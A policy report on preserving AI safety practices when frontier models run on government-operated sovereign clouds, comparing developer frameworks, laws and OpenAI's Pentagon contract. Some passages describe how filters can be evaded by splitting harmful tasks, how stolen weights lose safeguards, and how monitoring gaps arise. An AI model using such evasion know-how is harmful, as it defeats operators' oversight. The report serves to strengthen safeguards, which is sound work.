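# Keeping AI safety practices intact in custom deployments for governments

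## What a government deployment changes about who controls the model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable AI models and mostly sell them as a service. A customer sends a question to a data centre the company controls and receives an answer, but never holds the model itself. Many governments now want the model to run instead on a national cloud, on a classified network or in a building they own, often with a local company in charge of the machines.

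A sovereign deployment keeps data, operations or legal control within the government's own jurisdiction. It splits work that one company used to do alone between a developer, which trained the model and holds the rights to it, and an operator, which runs the machines on which the model is deployed. The operator may be a cloud company, a national partner or the government itself. The developer normally owns or rents the machines and decides what runs on them. In a sovereign deployment, they may be run by a ministry or a telecoms company that had no part in the developer's safety work and owes the developer only what the contract requires.

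Developers designed most of their safety practices for systems they run themselves. They test each model before release, watch how people use it, report what goes wrong and guard the model against theft. All of this depends on access that developers have by default in their own services but have to negotiate for anywhere else.

### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and the safety stack

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by many connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections whenever the model makes mistakes. These strengths are called weights. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. People can copy and move weights like any other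 data, and anyone who has a copy and suitable chips can run the model without the developer.

In May 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, received the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), an article for Vox, describes the delivery. In a passage reproduced in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrives with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by late August o3 was running on a classified network, on a supercomputer called Venado that three national laboratories share. Their research there includes the ageing of plutonium.

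To answer a request, a machine must have the model's weights loaded and must process both the request and the answer. Whoever administers that machine can therefore copy the model, read the conversations, or both, unless special hardware prevents it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a narrower set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a general model fine-tuned on radiological images. A government might fine-tune a model on its own statutes or on a language the original training data barely covered. Adapting a model to a country's language, law and norms is called localisation. Developers localise models by fine-tuning them, and also with written instructions and filters that don't change the weights.

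People rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Much of what limits misuse is part of the system. This report refers to a developer's protections collectively as the safety stack. The stack includes refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, and classifiers, which are smaller models that read requests or answers and flag or block the prohibited ones. It also includes logs, human reviewers, and staff who can suspend an account. Only refusal training is stored in the model's weights, so somebody has to install, run and pay for the rest at every new site.

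Developers use several layers of safeguards because each layer sometimes fails. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that one crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers update their models as they learn of new attacks, and attackers keep looking for more, so safeguards that are not updated after delivery will probably become less effective over time, even if nobody tampers with them.

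### Four practices and the access they need

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, before release and again after any important change. The developer needs to test the version people will actually use, not just the weights, because the system will behave differently if an operator switches off a filter or connects a database. In its own service, the developer trains and tests the model until it is satisfied with the results, and no outsider can alter the model between the last test and the first use. An operator who can fine-tune the model or rewrite its instructions can alter it after that last test. The language of a deployment can add to the risk, because researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, and governments often want localised models for those languages.

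Monitoring means looking for misuse and malfunction once the system is in use. The developer needs to see requests and answers, or at least the alerts that classifiers raise about them. It also needs to know which alerts concern the same user, because a patient attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report*, a would-be car thief asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car, and in another which wires to touch together. A filter that reads one message at a time may well pass both. An analyst who can see both under one account might connect them and close the account. This is routine in the developer's own service, where every request passes through machines it controls. The report assigns monitoring to the "deployer", which in a sovereign deployment is usually the operator.

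To report an incident, a developer must learn that something went wrong, have the records to reconstruct it, and be free to share the facts with an authority or other customers. Within one company, the people who notice a failure, those who hold the logs and those who must notify a regulator can all talk to each other, and they can usually fix the fault for everyone. A company that hosts a closed model, keeping the weights to itself, can roll out a fix to all users, but a developer that has published its weights cannot make anyone install one. A developer with copies in half a dozen national facilities knows who has the model but may need each operator's help to repair it.

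The fourth practice, weight security, protects the model's weights from being copied. It requires control over who enters the building, who administers the machines and what leaves over the network. A thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that restrain its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but it cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

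A government site can be at least as secure as the developer's own. Governments have classified intelligence about attackers that developers lack, and a guarded building with no internet connection blocks many ways of stealing the model's weights. But each additional site holds another copy of the weights, which the site's own staff could steal. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a range of ways to share a model, from total secrecy to free download. Giving the weights to one government is far more restrained than publishing them, because the recipient is known and bound by contract. In both cases, however, the developer cannot be sure of getting every copy back.

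### Three kinds of sovereign cloud

How much access the developer keeps depends largely on who runs the cloud. In July 2026, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues). The brief sorts the offerings of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) into three kinds.

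In the most familiar kind of government deployment, a large cloud company owns and runs everything but adds technical controls. It may guarantee that processing stays within a region, or use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is processing it. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers hold their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, which leaves the data unreadable to Microsoft.

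Alternatively, a national company runs the cloud on the large company's technology and manages administrative access. In France, S3NS does this with Google's technology and Bleu does it with Microsoft's. Meinhardt and colleagues also put the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in this group, although it fits loosely because AWS owns it outright through German subsidiaries. EU-resident staff run it separately from the rest of AWS.

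The remaining kind is a disconnected cloud, a standalone installation on the customer's premises or in a secure facility. Cleared local personnel manage it. Some of these installations are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to outside systems. Google Distributed Cloud and the AWS Top Secret Regions are examples of disconnected clouds, and the buyers are mostly defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure bodies.

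Meinhardt and colleagues drew these distinctions to measure a customer's independence from its cloud supplier. The table below applies their three kinds to what happens to a model developer's safety work, which they did not address. Facts from their brief are in plain text, and inferences are in italics.

| Practice | Large cloud company runs it, with added controls | National partner runs it | Disconnected |
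|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | *The developer can test before release and retest the live system, if the contract gives it access.* | *It can test before handover. Retesting in place needs the partner's permission.* | *It can test before handover. Later it must test a copy kept at home or send cleared staff.* |
| Monitoring | Customers can hold the keys to their data. *Classifiers can still run beside the model, but the developer may see only their alerts.* | The partner manages administrative access. *The developer sees what the partner agrees to forward.* | The installation has no link to the company's global cloud. *The developer has no live view and relies on local reviewers.* |
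| Incident reporting | *The developer can investigate jointly with the cloud company, within limits the customer sets on its data.* | *It depends on the partner to notice, keep records and tell it.* | *It depends on the government, which may classify the facts.* |
| Weight security | The cloud company owns and runs the machines. *The developer may already trust that company with its weights.* | A local entity runs the machines. *Another company's staff come within reach of the weights.* | Cleared local personnel run the machines. *Theft over a network is harder, but the developer cannot check for copies.* |

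The cells describe likely starting points, and a particular contract could improve on any of them. For instance, a government might let a developer's cleared engineers into an air-gapped site, or a partner might forward every alert within an hour. If the cloud company is also the developer, as Google is when it supplies its own Gemini models, some of the negotiation in the left-hand column becomes unnecessary.

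Testing before handover is the safety practice least affected by a government deployment, because only the developer has the model until then. Monitoring is affected most. A developer that expects to see little after handover has reason to test the adapted version more thoroughly beforehand, write its access rights into the contract, and settle who will monitor for misuse in its place.

The disconnected clouds may not be fully disconnected. Meinhardt and colleagues report concerns that European defence agencies remain exposed to a "kill switch" because they are deeply integrated with American suppliers. A remaining connection is a danger to the ministry, but it would help a developer that needed to withdraw a faulty model.

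### Three meanings of "sovereign"

Sellers and buyers use "sovereign" to mean at least three different things: where the data is stored, who operates the machines, and whose law applies. A deployment can be sovereign in one of these senses without being sovereign in the others.

Keeping data in a particular location is the easiest request to meet. OpenAI offers data residency in Europe and Asia, which lets customers store and process their data locally. This changes little for the four practices, provided that OpenAI still runs the service and its staff are still allowed to look at what its classifiers flag.

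Who operates a model is a separate matter from where it is hosted. At Los Alamos, the laboratory, its data and OpenAI are all in the United States and under American law, so nobody had to worry about a foreign government. But the model runs on a government machine on a classified network, and OpenAI's ordinary monitoring staff presumably cannot see what the weapons scientists ask it. For keeping safety practices intact, who operates the model probably matters more than which country it is hosted in.

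Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European data protection law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that technical controls don't remove American jurisdiction. That seems right, since a company has little reason to make such promises about something that cannot happen. Clouds run by a national partner aim to avoid American jurisdiction by making the partner responsible for answering demands for data. The AWS European cloud offers less protection because AWS still owns it, even though its staff are European. Jurisdiction also affects safety work, most obviously incident reporting, where one country's secrecy rules may forbid a disclosure that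 another country's regulator requires.

None of the three meanings determines who controls the model. Governments that adopt OpenAI's models cannot retrain them independently or inspect the underlying system. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the company as selling access to AI capabilities rather than ownership. A ministry could keep its data in the country, have its own engineers run the machines and be subject only to its own courts, and still depend on a foreign company for every new version of the model. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that private providers may come to define sovereignty on their own terms. Some buyers acknowledge the compromise. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati AI company G42, told a panel that countries would have to be inventive, for example by using open-source models for some government services. Fortune (2025) quoted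 him as saying, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get."

### The number of deployments

The best-documented programme is OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025. It offered governments help building domestic data centres and a version of ChatGPT customised to their language and culture. Its first goal was ten projects (OpenAI, 2025). By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues could find 18 initiatives under way. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre building project, six dealt only with education, and one, in Australia, was a computing investment outside Stargate.

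Not all eighteen initiatives are sovereign deployments. The researchers relied mainly on OpenAI's own announcements, and an education programme may involve no local machines. Even the Stargate projects vary in substance. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, whereas OpenAI has shelved its British project. Chile joined in November 2026 through a memorandum that is non-binding and commits nobody to invest or buy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*. Other governments subscribe. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* announced discounted ChatGPT Enterprise for state and local agencies, which is a large government purchase of an ordinary product.

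The count also leaves out disconnected clouds, which Meinhardt and colleagues did not try to map because too little about them is public. These are the deployments in which a developer can see least. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four authors consults for Google. The donors are unlikely to have wanted the brief's main conclusion, which is that these products often rearrange dependence on American companies without removing it.

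In a May 2025 security statement covering the countries in its programme, OpenAI promised that nobody would gain access to its models without its direct approval and that every deployment of a new model would first undergo a risk evaluation. It added that some advanced models might be unsuitable for some environments. If a government controls who enters the building where a model runs, OpenAI needs its cooperation to keep the promise about access. OpenAI did not specify whether a fine-tuned national version counts as a new model and would therefore need an evaluation. It also did not name any models, environments or tests, so outsiders cannot use the statement to check a particular deployment.

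## Setting the standard: what safety frameworks and laws require of every deployment

To judge whether a safety practice is still followed after a model moves to a government's machines, a reviewer needs to know what the practice was supposed to be. The developer's safety framework is the obvious place to look. It is a published policy that specifies the tests, safeguards and security required for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, but none of these frameworks has a section on sovereign deployments, so a reviewer has to infer the requirements from general wording.

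### The versions in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that promise with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, including some of the strictest requirements, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

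Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April.

OpenAI's position is less settled. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, which someone would have to pay for at any government site that adopted it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. The 2025 framework lists security controls for models at the lower threshold, "High". For Critical models it requires only that development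 halt until OpenAI has specified adequate controls, so a government offered a copy of Astra could not learn from it how secure its building needed to be. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and described a framework to codify them as still in progress.

### Models that somebody else hosts

No framework exempts a model for running on another organisation's machines. Google DeepMind's framework has the broadest wording. It defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google", which includes a ministry with its own copy of Gemini.

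OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally. It also covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions" of an existing model if earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant features. Handing the weights to an operator looks like a change of this kind. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports match each route to severe harm with the protections that block it. A report on ChatGPT can list OpenAI's own reviewers and account bans among those protections, but an air-gapped site has neither. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing, which is reasonable inside its own service but much less so at an air-gapped site. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

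Anthropic's policy is the hardest to apply. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on "all publicly deployed models" and on some models that it uses internally. The policy does not define "publicly deployed", and a version of Claude supplied only to an intelligence agency is neither public nor internal in the ordinary sense. The policy's contract review is more likely to cover such a deal. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, must review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it, and these should include a sovereign deal. The public might never learn the outcome, because Anthropic may redact its reports to comply with national security restrictions or contracts, although it promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

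### When an adapted version needs new tests

Google DeepMind treats versions from the same main training run as one model, so a version fine-tuned on a country's laws and language would not count as a new model. It fully assesses a model's dangerous capabilities before the first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google DeepMind runs lighter checks after further training to see whether a later version meets these conditions.

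These triggers depend on a model becoming more capable. Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to help with something harmful without making it more capable, and a localised version with that fault might never trigger a full reassessment. Google DeepMind intends to notice "substantial changes that invalidate our risk assessment", which could cover weakened refusals. But it hopes to learn of such changes partly from monitoring after release, which government deployments tend to restrict.

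OpenAI covers adapted models in a footnote. If the original model was below the High threshold, a version that OpenAI has fine-tuned, distilled (used to train a smaller model) or quantised (compressed by storing the weights less precisely) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think it is significantly more capable. The footnote does not exempt versions of a High or Critical model, and it covers only changes that OpenAI makes itself. If a ministry does its own fine-tuning, the rule on changed deployment conditions applies.

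OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure, acknowledges that fine-tuning can change a system's behaviour and that risk scores may therefore need "ongoing validation". It adds that a risk acceptable in one product setting may be high in another. On that reasoning, whether the old test results still apply to a national version of ChatGPT matters more than whether it counts as a "new model".

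Anthropic has no specific rule for adapted versions. It will publish a separate analysis between its regular reports if a publicly deployed model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but a localised Claude would rarely qualify. The 2024 version of the policy was stricter on this point, calling for a comprehensive reassessment after six months of accumulated improvements from further training, or sooner if effective computing power had grown fourfold.

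### Whether security follows the weights

Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a standard that applies wherever a model is deployed. It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Models that could substantially increase the harm from cyberattacks or from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons should have "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's own AI researchers. Because the level applies to the model's weights, every copy presumably needs it.

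However, Google DeepMind may accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. The framework's account of how Google tests its defences refers only to "security infrastructure at Google", so a reviewer would want equivalent tests at the operator's site.

The controls OpenAI requires for models it rates High include data-centre security, strictly limited access, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits. Several are rules for OpenAI's own employees and their devices, so they do not bind the staff of a national telecoms company. The closest provision for outsiders is OpenAI's promise to vet and monitor suppliers.

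OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists protections for "unreleased model weights" without defining "unreleased". The protections cover a copy held by a ministry if the word means weights that OpenAI has not published for anyone to download, but not if it means models that are not yet on sale. The first reading is more plausible, because the second would leave out the weights of every product OpenAI sells. Even so, a government or an auditor should get OpenAI to confirm the meaning in writing.

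Anthropic's firm plan is to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", the safeguards and security controls it applies to its current models. It recommends security close to RAND's level 4 for the industry, but does not include it in its own firm plan. In May 2025 Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much, and that dangerous users were more likely to bypass the safeguards than to obtain stolen weights.

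Even if that argument holds in Anthropic's own offices, it does not apply to a sovereign deployment, where the insiders work for another company or for a government. Anthropic neither hired them nor supervises them. A reviewer should not accept "ASL-3" as a sufficient description of security at such a site until somebody has assessed the risk from local staff.

### Exemptions for trusted users

None of the frameworks exempts governments by name, but each contains a provision that a government could use.

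Among its existing protections, Anthropic lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". In a non-binding plan from October 2024, reproduced on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said it would vet such partners for trustworthiness and for the benefits of the intended use, to compensate for weaker safeguards. The policy adopted that month required access controls and monitoring for trusted users, instead of the intensive red-teaming (testing by people who try to break the safeguards) it required for general access.

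OpenAI's version is more flexible. For each route to severe harm, the company needs to make only "one or more" of three arguments: that the model resists misuse, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. In principle, OpenAI could forgo monitoring for a particular risk by arguing that a ministry's staff can be trusted. But that argument covers only people who are supposed to have access. The framework addresses theft through security controls, and it has separate safeguards for a model that causes harm on its own. Several of those safeguards depend on somebody watching what the model does.

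Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind may skip its assessment of dangerous capabilities for "low-risk external deployments", even for a model that has reached a dangerous level, if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. The framework gives the example of a small number of trusted testers, but its glossary more broadly includes "small scale and private releases restricted to particular external groups or organizations". A pilot in one ministry fits that definition, but a deployment across a whole civil service probably does not. Google alone makes this decision, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

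Some exemptions are justified. A biodefence laboratory has to ask about pathogens, and a classifier that blocks every such question makes the model useless to it. But developers offer these exemptions on the understanding that other controls, chiefly monitoring and access control, remain in place to compensate. In a disconnected deployment, the operator runs those controls, and it may be the same organisation that received the exemption.

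### OpenAI's commitments to partner countries

The May 2025 security statement for OpenAI for Countries is the only one of these documents that OpenAI wrote specifically for government partnerships. Its three commitments, as written, go further than the general framework.

The first is layered security. OpenAI states that a security framework covering information security, governance and physical infrastructure applies to "every OpenAI model deployment". It mentions hardware-backed security, strong cryptography and a zero-trust architecture, which doesn't trust users or machines merely because they are inside the network. It also promises to increase protection as its models become more capable. The statement explicitly covers all deployments, while the *Preparedness Framework* leaves its scope open to interpretation. However, it sets no minimum level of security, so two sites with very different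 defences could both satisfy it.

The second is the promise to approve everyone who gains access to OpenAI's models, information systems or intellectual property, and to oversee those people continuously. "Access" presumably means the ability to administer the system or reach the weights, since OpenAI cannot individually approve every civil servant who types a question into a chat window. On that reading, an operator would need OpenAI's approval before giving a new engineer the administrator's password, and a security service might well refuse to tell a foreign company who its engineers are.

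The third is the risk evaluation of new models. Because OpenAI accepts that some models may not suit some sites, the evaluation must be able to end in a refusal. The statement does not specify who would refuse, but the *Preparedness Framework* provides a procedure. The Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend different deployment conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Leadership may also decide without the group. A government that has already paid for a data centre will press for approval, so it would be better to agree before construction which models the site can hold.

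### Which deployments the law reaches

Laws now require parts of these voluntary safety frameworks. According to GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws place their main duties for frontier models on the developer.

The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, with extra duties for the most capable models. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, quotes the code's main safety commitments. Signatories promise safety measures that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle" and adequate cybersecurity for "models and physical infrastructure" over the same period. A model's lifecycle continues after handover, so these commitments should cover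 a copy running in a European ministry.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. A system that serves both a defence ministry and a tax office is therefore still covered by the Act. The exclusion refers to AI systems, whereas the developer's duties attach to the model. If the same model is on general sale in the EU, those duties presumably continue, and only the defence ministry's own system is excluded. The wording does not clearly settle whether the duties apply to a model trained solely for a defence ministry.

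A government that fine-tunes a model seldom takes on the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, whoever modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and localisation uses far less. The original developer is still responsible for the model it supplied, but there may be no provider responsible for the government's changes.

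SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that Anthropic called acceptable while warning that it might miss some powerful models. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by TensorFeed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, those companies must publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report before releasing a powerful new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Under the law, making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying counts as deployment, so delivering weights to a foreign ministry seems to qualify.

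California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so what that framework covers matters legally. It is often not the developer's best-known framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework meets the company's duties under the act (SB 53), while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stays voluntary. OpenAI's equivalent is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that it has "deployed externally". Its threshold for severe harm is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For the EU, OpenAI also commits to updating its report on a model if there are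 reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples include riskier integration into "OpenAI's systems" but not into a ministry's, though the general rule should cover both.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government," according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Weapons scientists' lawful use of o3 at Los Alamos therefore falls outside the definition, but the exclusion would not cover a foreign state's theft of the model's weights from the laboratory. It also does not cover other governments, including California's own.

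New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, in December 2025. It resembles California's law and applies to large developers' frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A sovereign deployment abroad would not by itself bring a developer under the Act, but the largest American developers already sell their models in the state.

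That leaves the operator with few duties under these frontier-model rules. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers, companies that host models, organisations that offer them to users, and the users themselves "to secure the systems they control". In a sovereign deployment, this would put a security duty on the operator, so governments that operate their own deployments would have to regulate themselves. OpenAI has a commercial interest in sharing the burden, but the principle is sensible because a developer cannot secure systems that someone else controls.

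### A baseline for reviewing a deployment

The following baseline combines the strictest wording in the three frameworks and OpenAI's statement, and adds a register of exemptions, a legal note and an outside check where those sources leave gaps. Each item should result in a document. Documents for a classified deployment may be secret, but a reviewer with the right clearance should be able to read them and should treat a missing one as a failure.

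1. The developer confirms in writing that its safety framework covers this deployment, and lists any part that it considers inapplicable.
2. A dated test report identifies the exact system in use, including its weights, instructions, filters and connected tools. The tests cover safeguards as well as capabilities, in the languages people will use.
3. Further fine-tuning, a changed filter, a new data connection or a move to another site leads to a written decision on retesting, which the developer's safety staff make.
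4. Every site protects the weights at least as well as the developer protects the same model in its own data centres. The assessment of threats includes the operator's staff.
5. The developer has approved everyone who can administer the machines or reach the weights, and holds a current list of them.
6. A register records every exemption from a safeguard, with the users it covers, the reason, the control that replaces it and the organisation that runs that control.
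7. A named team reads the alerts and can suspend a user. If the developer cannot see the alerts, somebody independent of that team checks its work.
8. The operator has agreed to tell the developer about serious failures and suspected thefts, in enough detail for the developer to act.
9. The developer and the government have agreed which findings would stop the deployment, and which future models the site may not hold.
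10. A legal note lists the laws that apply, any exclusion the parties rely on, and what they will do voluntarily in place of an excluded duty.
11. The person responsible for the developer's framework has approved the deployment, and somebody who works for neither the developer nor the operator has checked the evidence.

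## Writing the safety terms into the contract

A developer's safety framework binds only the developer, so a rule such as "the developer approves every administrator" must be in a contract before anyone can insist on it. To be enforceable, the term must specify who has to do what. Someone must also be able to detect a breach and have a remedy they would be willing to use.

Most of these contracts are unpublished. The fullest public example is OpenAI's agreement to run its models on the classified networks of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, the day after the deal, and added new wording on 2 March. The post quotes some clauses and describes others, but the full text of the agreement is not public, as MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To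 U.S. Government For Security Review* points out.

The clauses OpenAI quotes all concern what the department may use the models for. OpenAI only describes the terms that matter most to a safety team, such as control of the safety stack. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found partial support for that description in more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. One OpenAI document, dated 27 February, has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

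### OpenAI's agreement, term by term

OpenAI has three "red lines" for the department: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The terms below are supposed to enforce them.

The deployment is cloud-only, so OpenAI does not put its models on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field such as those aboard drones. Its safeguards therefore stay between the user and the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) notes that a cloud system is also easier to cut off if something goes wrong. OpenAI would have a fair chance of noticing a breach, because somebody would have to copy the weights out of a system whose safeguards OpenAI runs. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on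 the device. That is too strong, because a model in a data centre can still choose targets for a weapon elsewhere. According to Biddle, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in its bombardment of Iran.

OpenAI writes that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not supply models with guardrails disabled. On that description, the department cannot order it to remove a classifier. OpenAI could detect tampering because it runs the stack itself. But it could also use its discretion to weaken safeguards to please a customer, and outsiders would probably never find out.

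The department has at least proposed weaker safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version of an earlier OpenAI contract. A separate document shows that both sides accepted an expanded version of the contract, with the same number, on 6 February. OpenAI replied that the clause came from a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have some reason to be cautious about its framing, but the document came from the government. The safety teams on both sides should hold the signed version, because staff at a deployment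 site will struggle to follow the text in force if the government's own lawyer cannot readily identify it.

OpenAI's main way of detecting misuse is its right to run and update classifiers. OpenAI claims that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It should notice if a classifier stops running or an update fails to install. Misuse is harder to recognise, because a classifier processes only what passes through the model. Those inputs and outputs may not show whether a list of names came from a foreign intelligence file or from a data broker's records on Americans, or whether an officer checked a target after the model suggested it. An alert is also of little use unless someone at OpenAI is allowed to read it, and OpenAI has not published the rules for that.

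Cleared staff could supply some of the missing context. OpenAI promises that engineers will work alongside the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". A clause Biddle found in the document of 27 February allows OpenAI to send the engineers to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings" to help the military install and use the system. These engineers may well notice a misuse, but they are also under pressure to keep the customer happy. OpenAI has not disclosed how many researchers are involved, what they can see, or whether they can stop anything. It is also unclear whom they could tell, since secrecy rules may prevent them from describing a classified misuse to their own managers.

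The department mainly gains permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It does not have to ask OpenAI about each new use, and its own lawyers make the first judgment about what is lawful. OpenAI would have trouble detecting a breach because it would need to know both the facts of an operation and the legal advice behind it. The clause also requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" but does not name any, so this requirement adds little if those protocols are weak or missing. A March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner criticised the department's January AI strategy as "conspicuously silent" on governance.

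The surveillance language changed within days. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to permit monitoring under some constraint. The amendment of 2 March forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also expressly covers personal data that the government buys commercially, which was an improvement. Critics objected to the word "intentionally", which a former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) was a "get out of jail free card". The objection has force because one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and a clause limited to intentional surveillance would not cover that.

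OpenAI also said the department had agreed not to let military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Neither of the two clauses OpenAI published on 2 March contains this exclusion. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract. Carson is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the wording. Compliance with the exclusion would be easy to check, because an NSA account is much easier to spot than an unlawful purpose.

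The weapons language is narrower than OpenAI's red line. It forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...", so it has no effect where no rule requires that control. The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same kind of condition. Yet an OpenAI spokesperson told Biddle that the signed agreement bars using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no such condition. Bloomberg observed that Altman's public commitment to human responsibility for the use of force closely followed existing Pentagon policy and did not go as far as Anthropic's demand for a ban on fully autonomous use.

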